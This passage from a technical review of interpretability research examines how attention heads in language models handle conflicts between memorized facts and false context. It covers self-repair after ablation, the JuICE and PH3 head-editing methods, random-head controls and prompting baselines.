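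A component with a negative γ can still support the right answer. Its contribution in the intact model is own + γ, so with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.3, it adds 0.5 to the right answer normally and 0.8 when the core is neutral. Most people would call that a backup that is already partly active. GPT-2 small's backups may be like this, since Gong and colleagues found that together they added 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers. For these heads, Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence of a gradual response that exists before the ablation, but "opposition" seems the wrong word for it and fits L10H7 much better.

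### Both kinds of repair, in different proportions

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both weaker suppression and other compensation. They used the same kind of sentence about two people and removed the heads that retrieve the right name. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten of these heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads suppressing the name less, 0.51 from changes in other heads and MLPs, and the rest from rescaling.

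The proportions vary widely even within one family of models. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed retrieval heads from three Pythia models. The heads' combined direct effect was roughly 0.8 logits. A negative drop means the correct name's lead grew.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weaker copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
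| Other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| MLPs | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Rescaling | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drop in the right name's lead | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

Both smaller models more than made up for the loss, but in different ways. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair came from weaker copy suppression. In Pythia-1B, nearly all of it came from other heads, and a single head was enough to account for 90% of the increases the researchers saw on a separate set of prompts.

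The "other heads" row is a net change, so along with the backups it would also include any head outside the copy-suppression group that had been opposing the answer and stopped. But a further test suggests that many of these heads do differ from copy suppressors. The researchers left the retrieval heads in place and hid their output only from selected later heads. The copy suppressors responded, but the backups hardly did, so the backups must respond to something else that changes when the retrieval heads are removed. Any fixed coupling between the backups and the retrieval heads would therefore run through other components.

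In Pythia-12B, about two-thirds of the damage remained, which suggests that ablation may be a better guide in larger models. However, results from models of similar size vary too much to rely on this. Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of what it lost, whereas the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B restored about 70%. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and tested recall, so it is unclear which difference matters. Pythia-12B also compensated for some of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues prevented both the backups and the copy suppressors from adjusting, the drop grew from 0.58 to 1.02 logits.

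### Whether a model can have "the" memory head

A memory head may be correctly labeled even if removing it brings in a backup, because it does supply "Warsaw" in the intact model. But it is not the model's only source for that answer, and someone who wants the contextual answer would have to remove the backup too. Ranking heads in the intact model is likely to miss the backup, so they would need to search again after the first removal, as Gong and colleagues did, and possibly more than once.

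Standing opposition has almost the reverse implication. In the opening table, the opposed head is the only source of "Warsaw", so removing it leaves no support for that answer. The drop is only 1.2 logits because the net support was only 1.2. Ablation correctly measures how much the output depends on the head here, and the direct effect of 3.0 overstates it. Calling it the memory head could be reasonable.

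In this case, the opponent is more likely to be mislabeled. It lowers the Warsaw logit by 1.8 and leaves the London logit unchanged, so ranking by logit difference would label it a context head even if it takes no information from the false sentence. Deleting it would make the model answer "Warsaw" more often, which would seem to confirm the label, although the component only regulates how strongly the model expresses what it recalls.

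A gap between a head's direct and total effects therefore suggests that something compensates for the head's removal, but doesn't identify what. It would help to remove the suspected compensator from the intact model and, separately, to hold it at its original output while removing the head. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the circuits that would replace that layer. Both matter to someone choosing which heads to delete.

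None of these experiments measured self-repair in a knowledge conflict. The sentences about Mary and John involve copying from the prompt, with no competing memorized answer. McGrath and colleagues tested recall with no false context, and Rushing and Nanda didn't separate conflicts from the rest of their ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues' false statements come closest, since they contradict what the models have learned, but the models judged the statements instead of choosing between two cities.

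The closest link to conflicts is L10H7, which contributes to self-repair in the sentences about names and also suppressed "Google" in the iPhone prompts. Its behavior suggests that self-repair in a conflict could be stronger for context heads than for memory heads. Removing a head that copies "London" leaves a copy suppressor with less of a prediction to suppress, and its weaker response offsets part of the loss. Removing a head that recalls "Warsaw" wouldn't have the same effect, because "Warsaw" isn't in the prompt for the copy suppressor to attend to. Any repair would have to come from elsewhere, such as the erasing MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found. Single ablations would then understate the effects of context heads more than those of memory heads. Measuring the direct and total effects of both groups on the same conflict prompts would test this.

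## What trials of head interventions show

People who edit heads to control a model usually edit several at once, so the combined effect matters more than the effect of removing each head. They also don't need clean labels. If editing a set of heads makes "Warsaw" more likely on every kind of prompt the model will receive, and does no harm elsewhere, it hardly matters whether those heads also carry information from the prompt. Fixed sets of mixed heads have steered models well, but choosing a good set takes more than ranking heads one by one.

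### Removing several helpful heads at once

Li and colleagues used a few prompts about capitals, each with a coherent passage supporting a false capital, to look for heads in Gemma whose removal made the true capital more likely. They then removed the most effective heads on the remaining prompts. The true capital's probability rose from 0.03 in the unedited model to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten.

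Probabilities don't add up as logits do, so the ten separate gains needn't sum exactly. A fall after removing all ten heads together is still surprising, because removing each one alone had helped. Li and colleagues think the edits interfere with each other. Removing a head changes the residual stream that later heads read, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it. In their toy model, the second head recalls "Warsaw" once the first is gone, so deleting both removes the support for the right answer. Self-repair can also make one removal change the effect of the next.

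There are two more mundane explanations. The researchers selected heads using only a few prompts, so some of the lower-ranked heads may have looked helpful by chance. Removing ten heads may also have damaged the model and shifted probability to unrelated words. The true capital's probability alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

### How JuICE works

JuICE, short for Just Run Twice, is Li and colleagues' method for avoiding this interference. It works as follows:

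1. Take four facts about capitals and write each one as a prompt with no conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict.
2. Scale each head up and down by several factors, one head at a time, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
3. Discard every head that makes the wanted answer less likely in any of the three conditions. Of the rest, keep the five best (ten in larger models) to strengthen and the same number to weaken.
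4. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of these heads.
5. Run the model again on the same prompt, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head now writes. The factor is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

The filter in step 3 would exclude head (9, 3), for example, because its effect reversed between the two kinds of conflict. The filter tests whether a head's effect is stable, but not whether the head promotes answers from only one source. A head that promotes both cities can pass as long as scaling it helps the wanted city.

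The last two steps deal with interference between edits. A factor of −1 subtracts a head's saved output from its current output. If no earlier edit has affected the head, the two outputs are equal and the subtraction deletes the head as usual. If earlier edits have changed what the head writes, the subtraction removes only its original contribution and keeps the change.

The toy model shows why this can matter. With the constants used earlier for a model that answers "London", the logits are:

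| Intervention | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Delete the first head | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Delete both heads | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subtract both saved outputs | −0.30 | 0.15 |

Deleting both heads leaves the model with no basis for choosing an answer. Subtracting their saved outputs instead keeps the extra support the second head gives "Warsaw" after the first head is gone, so the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues prove that subtraction works in their toy model when copying strongly dominates, and the same formulas give the right answer here.

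In this example, the mixed head's saved output supports both "Warsaw" and "London", so a factor of −2 would subtract too much of both. Warsaw's logit would fall to about −0.13, below that of unrelated words. The strength of the edit therefore needs tuning. Li and colleagues used a validation set for this, so JuICE needs more labeled examples than the four used to select heads.

Deleting a head can work better than subtracting its saved output. For example, a backup head might write nothing in the intact model but promote "London" once another context head is removed. Deleting the backup head would prevent this, but subtracting its saved output, which is zero, would not. JuICE is unlikely to select such a head because it tests heads one at a time in the intact model, but the head would still be there to promote "London".

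Li and colleagues compared JuICE, which uses two runs, with a single-run variant called JuNE (Just Run Once), which scales the same heads' current outputs. When they repeated the combined test, adding heads sometimes made JuNE less effective, while JuICE stayed effective. Since both methods edited the same heads, unlucky selection can't fully explain the earlier drop.

### Making models rely on memory

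The main trial used six base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. The researchers used only the capitals to select heads. They compared JuICE with two other methods. One instructs the model to ignore the context. The other, PH3, uses path patching to find heads that oppose the wanted answer and then zeroes them. The table gives average accuracy over the six kinds of fact, in percent.

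| | Gemma, no conflict | Gemma, substitution | Gemma, coherent | Llama 3, no conflict | Llama 3, substitution | Llama 3, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Instruction | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

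JuICE nearly eliminated the effect of the false context in both models. Part of this gain came from running the model twice, which added about 21 points under coherent conflicts in Gemma and 11 in Llama 3. In Llama 3, the single-run variant was no better than PH3 under substitution conflicts but far better under coherent ones, as expected if discarding inconsistent heads matters. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding those heads, because PH3 only deletes heads, while JuICE and its single-run variant also strengthen some.

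The PH3 results may also understate what pruning can do. Jin and colleagues pruned up to 15% of heads. Li and colleagues say they followed this setting, but they list their options as numbers of heads, also up to 15. If they meant heads and not percentages, they pruned far fewer heads in the larger models.

The results for separate kinds of fact in Llama 3 show where PH3 failed.

| | Unedited, no conflict | PH3, substitution | PH3, coherent | JuICE, coherent |
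|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 97.3 |
| Official languages | 96.3 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 95.7 |
| Sports | 84.1 | 86.5 | 14.1 | 95.9 |
| Authors | 55.6 | 87.4 | 4.9 | 88.7 |
| Founders | 61.1 | 48.9 | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| Headquarters | 80.3 | 55.3 | 9.4 | 74.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that heads found by PH3 transfer only to closely related facts. That is true here of coherent conflicts, but under substitution conflicts the same heads also worked well for sports and authors. The problem appears only when both the topic and the kind of conflict change, so testing only coherent passages about capitals, or only single false sentences about sports and authors, would have missed it.

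PH3 also lowered Gemma's accuracy at naming authors from 73.0% to 33.3% when there was no conflict, so the pruned heads must have been helping with that task. Jin and colleagues had warned that pruning might affect a model's other abilities.

JuICE also raised StableLM 2's accuracy on questions about authors from 6.3% to 56.2% when the prompt contained no false context, so its gains don't come only from resolving conflicts. Li and colleagues describe such gains as better factuality. But the edit may instead have made the model answer with a name rather than continue the sentence in some other way. We can't tell without an analysis of the wrong answers.

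Rewording the prompts weakened the method somewhat. In Llama 3, JuICE's accuracy fell from about 84% to 71% under both kinds of conflict when the researchers drew at random from several templates. That is still far better than the unedited model, which scored below 2% on the reworded conflicts, but calling the method "highly robust" seems generous. PH3 also slightly outperformed JuICE in OLMo 7B under substitution conflicts, scoring 78.4% against 77.5%.

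*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), by a separate team, applies JuICE to a different problem, in which a model has learned two contradictory facts in training and the prompt supports neither. It reports success rates from 0.839 in Qwen3-4B to 0.994 in OPT-2.7B on synthetic biographies. Conflicts from real training data were harder to resolve, apparently because fewer heads were decisive.

Fouilhé and colleagues infer from the role reversals in Gemma that editing a single head may not steer a model reliably. JuICE is consistent with that, since it edits several heads and excludes those whose effect reverses. Its success shows that a small fixed set of heads can control which source a model uses, even if those heads have mixed roles. Choosing new heads at every step may be unnecessary, since Lin and colleagues' fixed retrieval heads did nearly as well in most models as heads chosen step by step.

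The trial did not test whether a model steered towards memory can still use a true passage, because the prompts without a conflict contained no passage. A model that ignored every document would score well in all three conditions.

### Making models follow the context

For the opposite goal, Li and colleagues used the altered passages of NQ-Swap and four tasks from MemoTrap, which require an unusual completion of a familiar phrase. They used one of these tasks, proverb endings, to select heads. They added contrastive decoding as a baseline, which runs the model with and without the context and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.

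| | NQ-Swap | Hate speech endings | History of science | Proverb endings | Proverb translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.5 | 51.2 | 72.9 | 24.5 | 50.1 | 43.4 |
| Instruction | 33.4 | 53.7 | 71.7 | 23.9 | 51.8 | 46.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 34.7 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 33.1 | 54.1 | 51.2 |
| PH3 | 25.3 | 62.2 | 78.4 | 48.5 | 63.6 | 55.6 |
| Single run | 26.5 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 33.1 | 61.8 | 53.4 |
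| JuICE | 35.3 | 78.4 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 66.8 |

JuICE has the best average, but more than 40% of its total gain comes from proverb endings, the task used to select the heads. Without that task, the averages are 48.2 for the unedited model, 57.4 for PH3 and 64.7 for JuICE. This reduces JuICE's lead over PH3 from 11 points to 7. PH3 scores higher than JuICE on the history of science.

JuICE barely beat contrastive decoding or a plain instruction on NQ-Swap, the dataset that matters most to someone who wants a model to follow retrieved documents. In OLMo, Phi-2 and StableLM 2, contrastive decoding beat JuICE there by 11 to 24 points. The evidence that head edits help models follow documents is therefore much weaker than it looks from the averages.

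### Four tests of what a head does

An edit can work even if its designer is wrong about what the heads do. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence for a head's role that researchers often treat as one: necessity, decodability (whether a classifier can read the task from the head's output), repair of the damage on the same prompt, and transfer to a prompt that requires a different operation.

The clock-time head in Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, passed every test but the last. It led a set of five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, but restoring it over the answer repaired only 0.06. The head therefore seemed to act while the model processed the question, as expected of a head that identifies the requested operation.

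The transfer results contradicted this. If the head had carried only the operation, the control copy should have had almost no effect, but it raised the addition answer more than the copy from an addition prompt did (1.338 against 1.209). It also reduced the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 62.5% to 50%, and even impossible answers became more likely.

Other heads failed in a different way. In Llama 3 8B, restoring one head repaired all of the damage on questions about properties of numbers, such as whether a number is odd, but copying its output to another prompt changed the relevant log-probability by only 0.001. A head in Mistral 7B gave the same result for dates. These heads may help process a prompt without determining which operation the model performs.

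Decodability was the weakest evidence, because the task could be decoded as well from randomly chosen heads in the same layers as from the selected heads. Information about a task seems to be readable in many parts of the model, and the model may not use most of them for that task.

Besides its partial coverage, the study never tested prompts that contradicted what the model had memorized. Its tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, with factual questions only as a control. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that a head lacks the function. In Qwen, a known function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task.

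A similar test could clarify what "context head" means. Suppose we record a head's output on a prompt claiming that the capital of Norway is Madrid, then copy it into the prompt claiming that the capital of Poland is London. If the model then answers "Madrid", the head carried a particular answer. If it answers "London", the head carried something closer to a signal to follow the prompt. A head carrying either one could look important in an ablation, but only the signal would be useful to copy between prompts. JuICE avoids the issue because it reuses a head's output only on the prompt that produced it.

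### Choosing heads to edit

Anyone selecting heads should test them on several kinds of conflict and several domains, including combinations not used to select them. One reason is that PH3 failed on coherent passages about sports and authors. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides another. It compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B followed a single false sentence on 26% of prompts, down from 68%, but still followed a coherent false passage on 95%, down from 98%. The other two model families behaved similarly. Testing tuned models like these with only single sentences would miss most of the cases in which they still follow false context.

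Pandere and colleagues also found that 8 to 10 of the 10 most important heads were the same before and after tuning, and they expect edits developed on base models to transfer to tuned ones. The base model's list of heads is probably a good starting point, but they compared only the lists and did not test the same edit on both versions. The strength of an edit might still need adjusting, because ablating context heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models.

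The tests should also include prompts with no conflict and prompts whose context is true. Otherwise, a model that has lost its knowledge of authors, or that ignores all documents, could pass.

The selected heads need to be tested together because their separate effects don't predict their combined effect. Li and colleagues' result with ten heads is the clearest example, and their result with three shows that a smaller set can work better. It makes sense to add heads gradually, test them on prompts that weren't used to rank them, and track how often the model gives the context answer, the memory answer, or neither.

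Random-head controls show how much of an effect would follow from editing any equal number of heads in the same layers. Pandere and colleagues ran this control in real knowledge conflicts. They replaced the outputs of five context heads, or five memory heads, with their averages and measured the change in how often the model followed the false context. They also did this with ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

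| | Five context heads | Random sets, average | Five memory heads | Random sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | −31 | 0 | +8 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | −10 | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | −41 | −3 | +20 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tuned | −12 | +2 | +15 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | −83 | 0 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | −34 | 0 | +25 | 0 |

The context heads had a larger effect than every random set in all six models, which rules out general damage to late attention layers as the explanation. The memory heads also had a larger effect than every random set in the Qwen and Gemma models, but not in either version of Llama. About 60% to 70% of the prompts concerned athletes' sports, so these results are weaker evidence about other facts.

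Comparing selected heads with a single random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested heads in a model that answers questions about images. They forced 100 heads to attend to one part of an image and compared the right answer's probability when that part was relevant and when it wasn't. For random sets of heads, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparison with just one of them could have made almost any selection look useless or excellent. None of the 12 selected sets was clearly better than random sets from the same layers, although some were clearly more necessary when the researchers stopped the heads from attending to the image.

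However, removing selected heads can do more damage than removing random ones even if the selected heads aren't specific to one function. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most disrupted the model's ability to copy word sequences. On new sequences, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws did as much damage. But the heads also mattered for arithmetic, and in a larger rerun their extra effect on copying was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Studies that remove context heads should therefore also compare them with random heads on tasks that the removal isn't supposed to affect.

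Huang also found a coding error that would invalidate any of these tests. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, so it didn't remove the intended head. None of the five heads that seemed most important under this faulty ablation were among the top five under the correct one.

The last requirement is a prompting baseline, since there is little reason to edit heads if an instruction works as well. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on capitals, an instruction to use the context raised Llama 2 7B's share of contextual answers from 53.7% to 96.6%, while pruning heads raised it to 97.4%. In GPT-J, the share was 64.5% with the instruction and 99.3% with pruning. Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect, as when telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory cut its share of parametric answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. The baseline should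 include changes of format as well as instructions, because asking GPT-2 small a direct question increased its factual answers about as much as strengthening two heads did.

Prompting also takes less computation than JuICE, which has to run the model twice and store the heads' outputs. But prompting can be combined with head interventions such as pruning. On questions about capitals, GPT-2 XL gave the contextual answer 68.9% of the time with pruning alone, 87.5% with an instruction alone and 95.1% with both.
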